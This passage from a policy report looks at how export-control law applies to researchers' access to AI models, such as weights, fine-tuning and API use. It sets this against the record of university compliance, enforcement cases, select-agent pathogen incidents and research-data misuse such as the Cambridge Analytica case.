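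Commerce might find more support in a provision on software keys. The bureau classifies a license key the same way as the software it lets someone use, and an API key also lets someone use software. But the provision was written for license keys, and an API key gives access to a service running on the developer's computers. The provision would help Commerce only if the model itself already required an export license.

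A more promising theory, which Harvard Law Review credits to the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, is that a model's output could count as technology if it contains information needed to make a controlled item. The developer plainly releases that output to the user. This theory fits a reduced-safeguard endpoint better than an ordinary chatbot, though it would not cover information that was already public. It also doesn't fit the June letter, in which Commerce required a license for the models and did not mention particular answers.

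Commerce based the order partly on its power over exports that might help military intelligence services in specific countries, including China and Russia, yet it applied the order to foreign persons from every country. It also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Mayer Brown found a factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but no precedent for a worldwide restriction on these grounds.

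On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a US company that had built its platform on Fable 5, sued in federal court in Washington. It asked the judge to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction against its enforcement (The Next Web, 2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports the company's claim that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, the main statute behind the regulations. Legion also argued that Fable and its answers were informational materials, which US sanctions law protects from some restrictions.

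Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored international access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion. The judge therefore never ruled on whether remote use is a release. Commerce could send another such letter, and a university would have only the old cloud opinions and the text of the regulations to rely on.

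Congress could settle the question by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the bureau regulate remote access to items under its jurisdiction. The bill was still pending at the end of June 2026. Mayer Brown reads it as a sign that the bureau lacks this power now. That reading is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes write a law to confirm a power an agency already claims.

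The bureau's November 2026 rule addresses remote access to chips, not to models. It requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center if the supplier knows that the center will provide large amounts of computing to companies based in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The threshold is 12 million units of processing performance, or about 760 high-end chips by the conversion that Perkins Coie used for the 2025 rule. Because the license requirement applies to the chips and their intended use, the rule doesn't establish that someone who sends a prompt to a model receives an export.

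### One laboratory and three kinds of access

A hypothetical US laboratory in December 2026 has an American professor and one doctoral student who is a Chinese citizen on a student visa. A developer gives the laboratory access to an unpublished frontier model, and no special letter from the Commerce Department covers it.

The developer's transfer of the weights to the professor within the United States is not an export, but the professor may make a deemed export by letting the student open the files. The weights are subject to the regulations because they are unpublished and did not come out of the laboratory's own research. Whether the student's access is a deemed export depends on whether the weights are technology or something closer to object code. The bureau's 2025 rule put them among technology entries, and its exemption for permanent employees would have made little sense unless sharing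 weights could be a deemed export. An article in the Harvard Law Review also concludes that access to weights is probably a release of technology.

The professor then needs to know whether any license requirement applies. The entry written for model weights no longer exists, so the developer must check whether another entry describes them. If none does, the student can probably work with the weights without a license, even though this is the most sensitive form of access. If an entry does describe them and requires a license for China, the professor must get one first or keep the files where the student cannot open them. The bureau will classify an item on request, and a university's export office can draw up a plan for controlling access.

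If the professor takes a laptop with unencrypted weights to a conference in Beijing, that is an actual export, even though the professor is American and shows no one the files. The exception for object code does not apply to a physical export.

If the student fine-tunes a model on the developer's computers, they see the training examples and the new model's answers, but not its weights. This appears to need no license under the cloud opinions. It might need one if the developer also explained confidential training methods to help the student, because that explanation could be a release of technology. The student's published findings would qualify for the research exclusion, but the new weights would not if the developer kept them secret.

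Under the ordinary rules, API access is the easiest case. The student receives only text, and the bureau's long-standing position suggests that no license is necessary. The main exception would be an answer containing unpublished technical information about a controlled item. But in its most dramatic action so far, the government imposed a license requirement that covered this same student's use of Fable 5 from 12 June until the end of that month.

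EU and UK law have no general equivalent of the US deemed export rule, so showing controlled technology to a Chinese student on campus usually needs no export license, while emailing it to China may. Help connected with weapons of mass destruction and some military uses can require a license even on campus. The UK also vets many foreign postgraduates in sensitive subjects before they arrive, through its Academic Technology Approval Scheme. Both the EU and the UK exempt basic scientific research, but they define it as research aimed at finding fundamental principles, so an applied AI project might not qualify even if the team planned to publish.

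If an American developer sent model weights to a laboratory in Munich, the weights would remain subject to US export regulations there. Showing them to a Chinese student at the laboratory could be a "deemed reexport", a release in one foreign country to a citizen of another. The laboratory would need to follow both US and European rules.

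## What audits and enforcement cases show about universities

US universities have had to follow export-control law for decades, and audits and enforcement cases give some evidence of how well they do it. Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), has reviewed the subject three times since 2006. The government has also penalized a few universities and prosecuted a few people who worked at them. Most violations in the university settlements were unlicensed shipments of ordinary research materials. In the most serious case, a professor went to prison for giving foreign students restricted military data.

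### Three government reviews

For GAO's *Export Controls* (2006), auditors visited 13 universities, chosen for their foreign student numbers, license applications and federal research funding. Most administrators said their institutions did almost only fundamental research, which is exempt from export controls. When the controls did apply, universities sometimes turned down the contract, staffed the project only with people who needed no license, or moved the work off campus. The six university-run laboratories the auditors visited all restricted access with measures such as badges and computer passwords. Such restrictions were less common on the main campuses, so a developer that wants to place something sensitive at a university should ask where it will be kept.

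The auditors mostly criticized the government. The Commerce Department processed 865 deemed-export licenses in fiscal year 2006, and all but about three (99.7%) came from industry. Officials worried that universities were misreading the rules, but neither Commerce nor the State Department, which regulates exports of military technology, had studied whether they were. State relied on exporters to report their own violations and had never made a compliance visit to a university. The small number of known violations from that period is therefore weak evidence that universities were complying.

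GAO recommended that Commerce and State use data on research and foreign students to find weak points. Commerce drew up an outreach plan and set up an advisory committee. State replied in 2007 that it lacked the resources for this analysis, and GAO closed the recommendation as not implemented.

GAO's *Export Controls* (2020) looked more closely at universities' programs. The auditors started with 292 universities that spent more than $15 million a year on research, narrowed the list to 35, and visited nine that were available, promising not to name the schools. They interviewed about 80 officials and compared the policies the officials described with eight elements from State and Commerce Department guidelines.

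| Element of a compliance program | Universities with it fully in place | Universities with it partly or not in place |
|---|---|---|
| Management support and clear responsibilities | 7 | 2 |
| Regular risk assessments | 5 | 4 |
| Licensing decisions, tracking and screening | 8 | 1 |
| Recordkeeping | 9 | 0 |
| Training | 7 | 2 |
| Internal audits | 5 | 4 |
| Procedures for reporting violations | 9 | 0 |
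| Written compliance manual | 5 | 4 |

The nine universities did well at keeping records but worse at checking whether their rules worked. The two that spent the least on research had more gaps than the other seven. The only university without an export control officer to run its program spent less than $30 million a year on research.

GAO scored the universities' policies but did not verify that anyone followed them, and nine universities are too few to represent the rest. The auditors also checked the websites of 100 universities picked at random. They found an export control officer or similar official listed on 33 of the 45 sites of universities with large research budgets, but on only 18 of the 55 sites of universities with smaller budgets. Some universities may keep this information on internal pages, but the gap is consistent with what the auditors saw on their visits. A developer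 that checks only whether an applicant works at a real university would treat both groups alike.

By January 2024, State and Commerce had carried out the three recommendations addressed to them, according to GAO. The Defense Department had not finished the fourth, which was to make its staff apply the research exemption consistently. Universities had complained that defense officials added publication limits to contracts for open research, which can disqualify a project from the exemption. The Federation of American Scientists' *GAO Warns of Possible University Export Control Violations* (2006) had already criticized GAO for mentioning this practice in its first review without pursuing it.

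GAO's *Export Controls* (2022) examined the agencies that enforce the rules, not the universities. Commerce had no method for deciding which universities were at greatest risk. The Department of Homeland Security had ranked about 150 of them, and the FBI had given its field offices information to help them set priorities, but each agency relied on a single risk factor. The agencies have since carried out all eight of GAO's recommendations. In June 2022, Commerce chose 20 universities for closer contact and assigned an agent to each. If those 20 later report more violations than others, the extra attention could be the reason.

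### How a compliance office works

A university's checks usually begin with paperwork from the professor. At all nine universities in the 2020 review, lead researchers sent their proposals to a central grants office, which passed anything that might involve controlled items to the export control officer. Seven also required researchers to answer questions about export controls. The office depends on those answers because it rarely knows the science as well as the professor. It may never hear about free AI access, since a professor can apply for credits or a seat without submitting a research proposal to the university.

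If a project involves controlled items, the officer and the professor usually write a technology control plan. It sets out how the team will secure the room and computers and what training people need. GAO found such plans at eight of the nine universities. Six required the lead researcher to sign, and at least four of those required everyone else on the team to sign too.

A plan can go out of date as soon as a new student arrives. Five export control officers reviewed every plan once a year, so for up to a year the professor may be the only person who knows who is working in the laboratory. One university checked timecards to see whether foreign researchers had started charging hours to a controlled project, but this would miss a visitor paid by somebody else. Another relied on the lead researcher to report changes to the team or the project. An official there argued that researchers were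 better placed to notice such changes, which is true, but a professor who reports one may have to stop work and wait for a license.

A technology control plan would suit model weights well, because it could specify which computer holds the files and who may open them. It would do less for an API key, which is not tied to one computer.

Screening is more automatic, and all nine universities had software that compares names with the government's lists of restricted people and organizations. Eight screened every foreign person and institution involved in a research project. Only four universities screened all foreign visitors. Another four screened some, and three of those had no formal process for reviewing visitors. At two universities, the visitor's host was responsible for monitoring the visitor's access.

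Screening finds only people and organizations that the government has already listed, so a new doctoral student will almost always pass, as will an American who carelessly shares a password.

Training has to make up for these gaps by teaching researchers to recognize problems. Seven of the nine universities required it before work on a controlled project began, and four of them repeated it every one to three years. Radical Compliance's *Report Flags Higher Ed, Deemed-Export Issues* singled out one official's comment to GAO that deemed exports were difficult to explain to researchers in an open academic setting.

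Universities can also report their own violations to the government, which usually reduces the penalty. All nine universities had a procedure for handling suspected violations, and seven had a hotline. At one, the export control officer investigates and the vice president for research decides whether to tell the government. Someone must first notice a possible violation, and that person is often the professor responsible for it or a student who depends on that professor.

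Three of the nine universities had disclosed violations. At one, a foreign person had gained access to military technology without authorization because neither the lead researcher nor the purchasing office knew that it was controlled. The university then began changing its procedures so that the export control officer would review such purchases before anyone placed the order. The decision would no longer rest with the lead researcher, who had made an honest mistake and could easily have repeated it.

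Officials at eight of the nine universities said they had enough resources for this work, but two of the nine gave no formal training. At another, a university-wide risk assessment had recommended more export control staff.

### Deliberate violations and missing licenses

J. Reece Roth, an emeritus professor at the University of Tennessee, deliberately broke export control law. He worked on plasma devices for military drones under a US Air Force contract and let two graduate students, one Chinese and one Iranian, work with restricted technical data. He also took some of the data to China. The university's export control officer had warned him that the project was restricted. A jury convicted him in 2008, a judge sentenced him to four years in prison the next year, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 2011.

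Of these cases, Roth's is the closest to what people fear about AI access, because a trusted professor decided who could see restricted material. It also shows the limits of a compliance office. The university employed someone who gave Roth the right advice, but he controlled the laboratory and ignored the advice.

In a much more ordinary case, the University of Massachusetts Lowell settled with the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in 2013 over atmospheric research equipment it had sent to Pakistan's space agency. Most customers could have received the equipment without a license, but the agency was on the Entity List, which names foreign organizations that need special permission to receive US goods. BIS imposed a $100,000 penalty and suspended it. Screening software could have caught the mistake, since the only problem was that the recipient was on the list.

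According to BIS's *Order Relating to Princeton University*, the university made 37 unlicensed exports of strains and genetic variants of an animal pathogen between November 2013 and March 2018. Chemistry World reported that the exports went to research institutions in 15 countries, including the United Kingdom and China. The materials, worth about $27,000 in total, needed a license for every destination because of controls on chemical and biological weapons.

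Princeton itself discovered the problem with its animal pathogen exports during a 2018 training session on export controls, according to The Daily Princetonian's *Princeton fined $54,000 for prohibited export of animal pathogens*. It reported the shipments to BIS and settled in 2021 without admitting or denying the charges. Princeton had to pay $54,000, hire an outside auditor, carry out an internal audit and send BIS two reports on its improvements. Townsend (2021), in *Biologics Researchers and Suppliers Beware*, warned other laboratories that the export rules also cover some common materials that cannot cause disease.

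Indiana University's case was similar but ended without a fine. Its fruit fly center supplies flies to laboratories around the world, and some of those flies carried a gene for one part of the poison ricin. JD Supra reports that they went to 30 institutions between about November 2017 and April 2021. BIS (2024) counted 42 violations involving 16 countries, and said the genes were not toxins by themselves and never endangered the public.

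Indiana reported the exports to BIS, cooperated with the investigation and admitted what it had done. It had to train its administrators and give two talks about the case to others in the field. BIS also imposed a one-year ban on certain exports but suspended it. The maximum fine at the time was $364,992 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater, so the maximum for 42 violations was at least $15.3 million. BIS waived the fine partly to persuade other universities to come forward.

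A more recent criminal case involved a university employee and a salesman. In a talk for universities, BIS (2025) said investigators had searched two homes and recovered shipments on their way out of the country. The employee and the salesman both lost their jobs. By the time of the talk, three people had pleaded guilty, and prosecutors had notified nine that they were targets of the investigation.

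| Case | What went to foreign recipients | How | Kind of violation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roth, convicted 2008 | Military technical data | Mainly shown to students in the US | Deliberate | Four years in prison |
| UMass Lowell, 2013 | Atmospheric research equipment | Shipment | Missing license | $100,000 penalty, suspended |
| Princeton, 2021 | Animal pathogen strains | 37 shipments | Missing licenses | $54,000 and two audits |
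| Indiana, 2024 | Modified fruit flies | Shipments | Missing licenses | Training, talks and a suspended export ban |
| University in GAO's 2020 review | Military technology | Access on campus | Researcher and purchasing office unaware | Self-disclosed |
| Employee and salesman, 2025 talk | Goods, some of them recovered | Shipments | Criminal | Three guilty pleas so far |

Universities that exported without a license would probably have received one in many cases if they had applied. BIS reviewed 680 applications from universities between 2014 and 2018, approved 74% and denied only eight, all for China, Iran or Russia. It returned the rest without a decision. The government would therefore probably have approved Princeton's shipments to British laboratories, and the violation was mainly a failure to apply. For a developer, the case is evidence that a laboratory can overlook a rule for years,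 but not that it would give a dangerous model to the wrong person.

Most of the penalties were for shipments, partly because shipments leave more evidence. Customs forms and courier receipts allow a university that discovers its mistake to count every parcel it sent. But there may be no record when a professor shows a student a restricted file. Such disclosures most resemble a leak of AI access and are the hardest violations to find, so their true share of cases is probably higher than the table shows.

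In August 2024, BIS published a note on trends in universities' self-disclosures of possible export violations. Export Compliance Daily's *Trends in University Disclosures Include Possible Entity List Violations, Biohazards, BIS Says* (2024) reported that some universities had been confused about how the rules classified their materials and when they needed a license. These universities responded with stricter training, better tracking and, at some schools, new compliance offices. The note covers only universities that made disclosures, so it does not show how common violations are at others.

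### How universities compare with companies

Companies also break export rules, and their largest cases are far bigger than those of universities. In 2023, BIS fined the disk-drive maker Seagate $300 million, more than 5,000 times Princeton's fine, for supplying the Chinese company Huawei without the required licenses. The difference mostly reflects the scale of the sales, which exceeded $1 billion, and does not mean that Seagate's employees were less careful than Princeton's.

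As with model leaks, nobody has the figures needed to calculate a violation rate for universities or companies. The government does count license applications, but they are a questionable substitute for the missing totals. Universities submitted about 0.4% of the applications that BIS reviewed between 2014 and 2018, and about 0.3% of those the State Department reviewed. By this measure, universities would look worse than companies if they were responsible for a larger share of violations than of applications.

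But counting applications leaves out the most important mistakes, because people who don't know they need a license don't apply for one. Princeton's 37 unlicensed exports equal about 5% of the applications that all US universities submitted to BIS in those five years. The low number of applications could mean that universities handle few controlled items or that they fail to recognize them.

Government officials had the same doubt about industry. A 2004 report by Commerce's inspector general, which GAO cited in its first university review, suggested that companies in fields such as chemicals and biotechnology were failing to apply for deemed-export licenses. GAO's companion report, *Export Controls* (2006), drew on interviews at 46 companies and was published on the same day as the university review. GAO used the title to call for the same remedies, assessing weak points and improving guidance,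 so it was dissatisfied with the government's oversight of both groups.

Self-reporting complicates the comparison further. In 2006, the State Department said that most of the disclosures it received came from companies, but companies also did most of the exporting. A well-run office will find and report more violations than a negligent one with the same number of mistakes, so a university with few reported violations may just have weaker checks. At one university in the 2020 review, an official checked a sample of research awards every month and found an error every few months, such as a foreign partner whom nobody had screened.

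A company can usually order its engineers to use approved computers and fire those who refuse. A university's export office can demand a signed plan, but professors choose their own students and run their own laboratories. This difference is a plausible reason to expect more lapses at universities. But companies have more controlled technology to lose and a commercial reason to ship it quickly. The reviews and cases don't show which effect is larger.

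### The universities' reply

Universities argue that most of their research is lawfully open and that outsiders therefore exaggerate the problem. Officials from three enforcement agencies largely agreed with the first point, telling GAO that export controls do not apply to most university research or to most of the technology that universities use and develop.

Universities also say that serious cases are few and often old. A representative of one university association told GAO in the 2020 review that when administrators asked the FBI for recent examples of students stealing controlled items, it often gave them cases more than ten years old. At a 2015 meeting, the FBI asked universities to report researchers who published in international journals and graduate students who worked late at night, both of which are common in science departments.

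The Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, gave universities another reason for suspicion. It aimed to find economic espionage and trade secret theft. Critics pointed out that prosecutors charged most of the indicted researchers with making false statements or hiding ties to Chinese institutions, not with theft or espionage. Counting those charges as leaks would overstate how much technology left the universities. Some members of Congress and Asian-American groups also feared that the government was singling people out by ethnicity.

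The reply is persuasive about export violations but less so about leaks. The same enforcement officials said that foreign adversaries mainly target university research that export controls do not cover, some of which is still sensitive. The agencies have no power to restrict foreign access to this research, so someone could take a great deal of it without adding to the enforcement figures.

The same is true of much AI access. A compliance office may not know that a laboratory has access to a model endpoint with reduced safeguards, so a developer would have to ask separately how the university controls its AI accounts.

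## Pathogens lost, mishandled or smuggled by researchers

US export law mostly controls where dangerous materials go. For the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, called select agents, the government also controls which institutions may hold them and which people may handle them. Unusually, it publishes yearly counts of the institutions, people and reported incidents, so incident rates can be calculated.

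### How the select agent system works

Select agents include the anthrax and plague bacteria, the Ebola virus and the poison ricin. The Federal Select Agent Program, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run, regulates who may have them. An institution must register before it acquires one. In its application, it lists the agents, the rooms, the planned work and every person who will have access, and inspectors visit before the program issues a certificate. The institution must normally renew its registration every three years and needs approval in between to add a room or an agent.

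Each person also needs approval. According to *Improving U.S. Biosafety and Biosecurity*, an official at the institution requests access for the person, who fills in a form and gives fingerprints, and the FBI checks government records. Approval lasts three years. In 2024 the program granted 4,210 new and renewed approvals, and the FBI identified 18 people whom the law barred, mostly because they were in the country unlawfully or had a serious criminal conviction. This check is far stricter than anything in Anthropic's team plan, but like export screening, it finds only people who already have a record.

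Laboratories keep an inventory of every stock. According to *Challenges and Practices in Building and Implementing Biosafety and Biosecurity Programs*, the inventory lists the source, date of receipt, number of vials and volumes, and an official checks it against the actual vials every quarter. Nobody may send a biological agent to another institution without the program's permission.

Inspectors can arrive unannounced, and they carried out 196 inspections in 2024. The program can suspend or revoke a registration, though it did neither that year. Institutions must immediately report any theft, loss or release, even if they later recover the material. A release means that a worker may have been exposed or the agent got past its first layer of containment, for example through a needlestick or a spill.

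### What the incident reports contain

At the end of 2024, 230 institutions were registered. Universities and colleges were the largest group, with 82 registrations, or 36%. State and local government laboratories made up 29%, companies 17%, federal laboratories 13% and private nonprofits 5%. Universities and colleges also held 38% of individual access approvals.

The program received 273 reports of releases that year, nine of losses and none of theft. Eight of the losses were record-keeping problems, such as a vial that someone had used up without updating the inventory. In the ninth case, the institution recovered the material. None of the releases made anyone ill.

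Most of the releases did not happen at registered institutions. Unregistered ones, such as hospital laboratories that find a select agent in a patient's sample, sent in 190 of the 273 reports. The rate for registered institutions is therefore

83 ÷ 230 = 0.36 release reports per institution,

or about one report a year for every three institutions. Dividing all 273 reports by 230 would give 1.2 and overstate the rate more than threefold. If all nine losses came from registered institutions, the rate of loss reports was 0.04, or one for every 26 institutions, and the rate of losses that proved real and permanent was zero.

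The record was similar in other years. Federal Select Agent Program figures for 2023 show no thefts, eight losses that were all record-keeping problems, and 215 releases. *Pathogen Security* gives a total of 727 reports for 2004 to 2010, none of them about theft. Investigators confirmed one of the 88 reported losses, a fungus that went missing in shipment, and the FBI concluded that a commercial shipping facility had destroyed it. *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins* found one report of a stolen agent in Canada's reporting system between 2018 and 2022, and in that case a student had threatened to steal an agent but had not done so.

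Theft therefore seems to be rare, although these figures include only thefts that somebody noticed and reported. With no thefts at 230 institutions in a year, the true rate could still be as high as 1.3% per institution per year, by the same formula that applies to AI grants with no leaks. A 2009 GAO review of high-containment laboratories cited experts who thought it highly probable that many incidents went unreported because they had no serious consequences.

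The program does not break down its incident figures by type of institution, so they do not show whether universities do worse than companies. In an older audit, the inspector general's office of the US health department (HHS OIG) reviewed select agent security at 11 universities and found serious weaknesses at all of them. Some weaknesses left agents vulnerable to theft, and because of poor records the auditors could not determine whether the universities had followed the transfer rules. The audit covered only universities, so it is not evidence that companies would have done better.

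### Thirty missing vials at Texas Tech

In April 2002, Thomas Butler, a plague expert and chief of infectious diseases at Texas Tech University's medical center, brought plague samples back from Tanzania for research. On 13 January 2003 he reported that 30 vials were missing from his laboratory, and FBI agents arrived within hours. According to the Fifth Circuit's *United States of America v. Thomas Campbell Butler* (2005), Butler eventually told the agents that he had destroyed the vials by accident. The Los Angeles Times' *Scientist's Trial Focuses on Money* reported that he later withdrew that statement and said he had made it under duress in a long interrogation.

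Prosecutors charged Butler with 69 crimes. Most concerned payments from drug companies and a government agency that he had allegedly hidden from the university. The jury convicted him on 47 counts, 44 of them about contracts and money. It acquitted him on the other 22: both charges of lying to the FBI, nine of illegally transporting plague bacteria, ten of fraud and one of tax crime. The acquittals covered every charge about bringing the samples into the United States.

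The three plague convictions concerned one package that Butler sent to Tanzania in September 2002. He had no export license, broke the rules for hazardous materials and described the contents as "laboratory materials". Butler told the U.S. District Court at sentencing that the bacteria belonged to Tanzania's government and that he had agreed to return them so that researchers there could continue the work. He received two years in prison and a $15,000 fine, and had to repay the university $38,675. The appeals court upheld the result.

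Nobody proved that the 30 vials of plague bacteria reached another person, or even that Butler had lied about them. He did make an unlicensed export to research partners, which resembled the later shipments from Princeton and Indiana except that a jury found he had acted willfully. Training would have added little, because he had correctly shipped infectious or other dangerous goods more than 30 times in the 1990s and had a document in his office stating the permit requirement for plague.

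### Infections that Texas A&M did not report

In February 2006 a researcher at Texas A&M University cleaned a chamber in which a team had sprayed *Brucella*, a bacterium that causes a severe fever, into the air. She had experience with tuberculosis and had come to help run the equipment, but the CDC had not approved her to work with *Brucella*. She was infected. CDC inspectors visited the campus for a routine check 13 days after the accident and noticed nothing, because she did not yet have symptoms and the university had not told them about the spraying experiments.

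Doctors identified the infection in April, and the researcher informed the university, which was supposed to tell the CDC immediately. The university did so only a year later, after an activist group, the Sunshine Project, found the case in documents obtained under freedom of information law. The CDC then found that the university had also failed to report raised levels of antibodies to *Coxiella burnetii*, the cause of Q fever, in several other workers.

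The CDC stopped Texas A&M's *Brucella* work on 20 April 2007 and all its select agent work on 30 June, according to AVMA's *CDC shuts down some research at Texas A&M* (2007). It sent 18 investigators in July. CIDRAP News' *CDC details problems at Texas A&M biodefense lab* (2007) listed their findings, which included at least seven instances of unapproved people having access to select agents, badly kept entry logs and three missing vials. The university said it had no sign of anything beyond an inventory problem and that the laboratory usually held about 35,000 vials, according to CIDRAP News' *Texas A&M chief vows to fix biodefense lab problems*. Three vials are less than 0.01% of that stock, and the poor records make the university's explanation believable but hard to check.

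Texas A&M paid $1 million in 2008 to settle the matter without admitting liability. It was the largest penalty so far for select agent violations, according to CIDRAP News' *Texas A&M fined $1 million for lab safety lapses*.

Part of the dispute was about what counts as an incident. University officials argued that they had to report an exposure only once someone fell ill, and for a time they stopped reporting raised antibody levels. The CDC disagreed. A developer that requires researchers to report "leaks" could have the same argument over a shared password that nobody is known to have misused, so its agreement should specify which events researchers must report.

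No biological agent is known to have reached an outsider. For researcher access, it is more worrying that unapproved people gained access and that mandatory reporting failed when the institution did not report. A routine inspection did not remedy that failure, but an outside group with a legal right to see documents did.

### Shipments out of Winnipeg and into Michigan

On 31 March 2019, Canada's National Microbiology Laboratory in Winnipeg sent samples of Ebola virus and henipaviruses, the group that includes Nipah virus, to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. The laboratory belongs to a government agency, the Public Health Agency of Canada. Xiangguo Qiu, a senior scientist at the laboratory, had helped arrange the shipment, and managers knew about it and allowed it.

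That July, the agency removed Qiu and her husband, Keding Cheng, who also worked at the laboratory, and dismissed them both in January 2021. It said the removal was not connected to the shipment. Government records released in February 2024 showed that Canada's intelligence service had assessed that Qiu deliberately passed scientific knowledge and materials to China and concealed ties to institutions there. Neither scientist had faced criminal charges by then.

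The laboratory sent the viruses openly, so they were not stolen, and its inventory would have been correct before and after. If the intelligence assessment is right, diversion did occur, but mainly through what Qiu knew and whom she worked with. Qiu also had an unpaid position at the University of Manitoba, but the access and the viruses came from her government job.

In June 2025, federal prosecutors charged Yunqing Jian, a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Michigan, and her boyfriend, Zunyong Liu, with smuggling a fungus into the United States. Customs officers had found the samples in Liu's backpack at Detroit's airport in July 2024. The fungus, *Fusarium graminearum*, damages wheat and other crops and is already common in American fields. Jian pleaded guilty in November 2025 to smuggling and making false statements, and a judge sentenced her to the five months she had already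 spent in jail.

Chengxuan Han, a doctoral student from Wuhan, had separately mailed hidden material related to roundworms to people at a University of Michigan laboratory. She pleaded no contest and was also sentenced to time served. In November 2025, prosecutors charged three more Chinese researchers connected with the university over further shipments of roundworm material.

Neither the fungus nor the roundworm material is on the select agent list. Jian and Han's offenses were bringing in biological material without permission and lying about it, although some headlines made the fungus sound like a weapon. Nothing leaked from the university. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a student who puts leaked weights on a laboratory computer. The university might not find out, which would be a problem for its security office but not evidence that it would leak a model a developer had entrusted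 to it.

### The anthrax letters

In the fall of 2001, somebody mailed letters containing anthrax spores to two US senators and several news organizations. Five people died and 17 fell ill. The Justice Department and the FBI concluded in 2010 that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's infectious disease laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, had carried out the attacks alone. Ivins had died of a drug overdose in 2008, before any trial, so no court has tested the evidence against him.

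Genetic tests linked the spores in the letters to a flask that Ivins looked after, but other staff may have had access to it. A National Academies review discussed the limits of quantifying the strength of that link. The FBI also relied on evidence such as Ivins's unexplained late hours in the laboratory around the times of the mailings.

If the FBI is right that Bruce Ivins mailed the 2001 anthrax letters, the deadliest known misuse of a select agent by an American researcher came from a military laboratory, not a university. Ivins was vetted more thoroughly than most universities could vet a postdoc. He worked at the laboratory for 28 years, held a security clearance, and passed a polygraph test about his possible involvement in the attack. Investigators also brought him samples from the attack to analyze.

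One case is still weak evidence about a whole class of institutions. GAO pointed out that several thousand scientists and technicians had similar opportunities over about 60 years, and only one was known to have used them. The attack also happened before Congress and the agencies tightened the select agent rules in 2002, and at the time nobody at Fort Detrick was specifically responsible for monitoring how scientists used the materials. The case shows that working for a secure government employer isn't enough to prevent misuse, but not that universities are safer.

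Penalties provide another rough comparison. HHS OIG's *Select Agents and Toxins* lists six settlements from 2008 to 2011. Two were with universities, including Texas A&M, and the others were with a company, a nonprofit and two institutions whose type is unclear. Universities therefore account for at least a third of the settlements, about the same as their 36% share of registrations in 2024. Six settlements are far too few to show a difference in either direction, but the allegations closest to diversion were against a Missouri company. It paid $110,000 over three unauthorized transfers of select agents and over documents that misstated when two of the transfers took place. In an earlier case in HHS OIG's *Select Agents and Toxins Archive*, a California laboratory paid $450,000 over vials it had sent to laboratories in two other states.

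| Case | Where the person worked | Select agent under US rules | Whether it went to another party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | Army laboratory, according to the FBI | Yes | Yes, in a deadly attack |
| Butler's shipment, 2002 | University | Yes | Yes, to research partners without a license |
| Butler's 30 vials, 2003 | University | Yes | Not shown |
| Texas A&M, 2006–2008 | University | Yes | Not shown; unapproved staff had access |
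| Winnipeg, 2019 | Government laboratory | Yes, though US rules did not apply | Yes, with the laboratory's approval |
| Michigan, 2025 | University or visiting researchers | No | Material came into the university |

The universities in these cases broke rules more often than they lost control of anything dangerous. But the table contains only famous cases, so it is not a fair sample.

### Counting vials and counting copies

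The FBI came to Lubbock the same day Butler reported 30 vials missing. An inventory can reveal the theft of whole vials, but it is much worse at detecting the theft of a small amount of material. The flask at Fort Detrick originally held a liter of liquid with 30 billion spores per milliliter, or 30 trillion in all. Experts told GAO that ordinary counting error could hide the loss of up to 5% of the material, which is 1.5 trillion spores. Someone who took more could have hidden the loss by adding water, and apparently nobody ever checked the concentration.

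Bacteria also multiply. In ideal conditions, a single cell that divided once an hour would have more than a trillion descendants after 40 hours. GAO therefore considered fully effective inventory control impossible with 2009 technology.

Model weights are even harder to track this way, because a thief can copy all of them and leave the original unchanged. An inventory of authorized copies may reveal one on the wrong computer or one that a laboratory should have deleted, but it will not reveal that someone copied the file to a private drive. Detecting that theft requires records of who opened the file and how much data left the machine. The thief also has a complete copy immediately, whereas someone who steals a trace of bacteria needs equipment and skill to grow it.

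Tracing a pathogen or a model can show where it came from, but not which of several people with access was responsible. Investigators used genetic markers to trace the anthrax letters to one flask, and a developer can similarly use a watermark to trace a leaked model to one customer's copy.

The parts of the select agent system that don't rely on counting samples would work better for model access. A developer could approve each laboratory member by name, require permission before anyone passes access to someone else, end access when a person leaves, and make unannounced checks. The Texas A&M case suggests that the developer shouldn't rely on the host university's own reports, so it would also want its own logs.

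All this would be excessive for an ordinary chatbot account but reasonable for the few laboratories that hold unpublished weights or use a model with its safeguards off.

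## Controlled research data passed on or misused

Restricted datasets are the closest university precedent for model weights, because a thief can copy either without removing the original. Custodians, the organizations that hold such data, have often sent researchers whole files under signed terms, much as Meta did with LLaMA, and then struggled to get the copies back.

### Facebook data and a political consultancy

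In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology lecturer at the University of Cambridge, collected Facebook data through a personality quiz and passed it to the group behind Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. About 270,000 people installed the quiz app. At the time, Facebook also let apps collect information about their users' friends, and it later estimated that the data covered up to 87 million people.

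Kogan got this access as an app developer, through a company he had co-founded. Like every developer, he had to accept Facebook's platform policy, which prohibited him from passing the data on in this way. The company claimed the right to do so in the app's own terms, and Facebook had not objected. Kogan told a British parliamentary committee in 2018 that a policy Facebook didn't enforce was not really its policy. Facebook deserves that criticism, though it is a poor excuse for what happened to the users' data.

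The Guardian reported the transfer in December 2015, more than a year after Kogan began collecting the data. Facebook removed the app and obtained written assurances that the recipients had deleted the data. In March 2018 the Observer and the New York Times reported that copies still existed. The US Federal Trade Commission alleged that the app had falsely told users it would not collect their names. In 2019 Kogan agreed to a settlement that required him to destroy the data. Facebook paid $5 billion to settle the commission's charges over this and other privacy failures. The British data regulator had already fined Facebook £500,000, the legal maximum at the time.

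No vetted academic program was involved in this case, although Kogan worked at Cambridge. The university was stricter than Facebook. The Guardian reported in 2018 that a Cambridge ethics panel had refused to let Kogan use the app's data for academic research. The part of the case that applies to model weights is the false assurance of deletion, because a developer that asks a laboratory to delete a model has no better way to check than Facebook had.

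### A professor with unapproved collaborators

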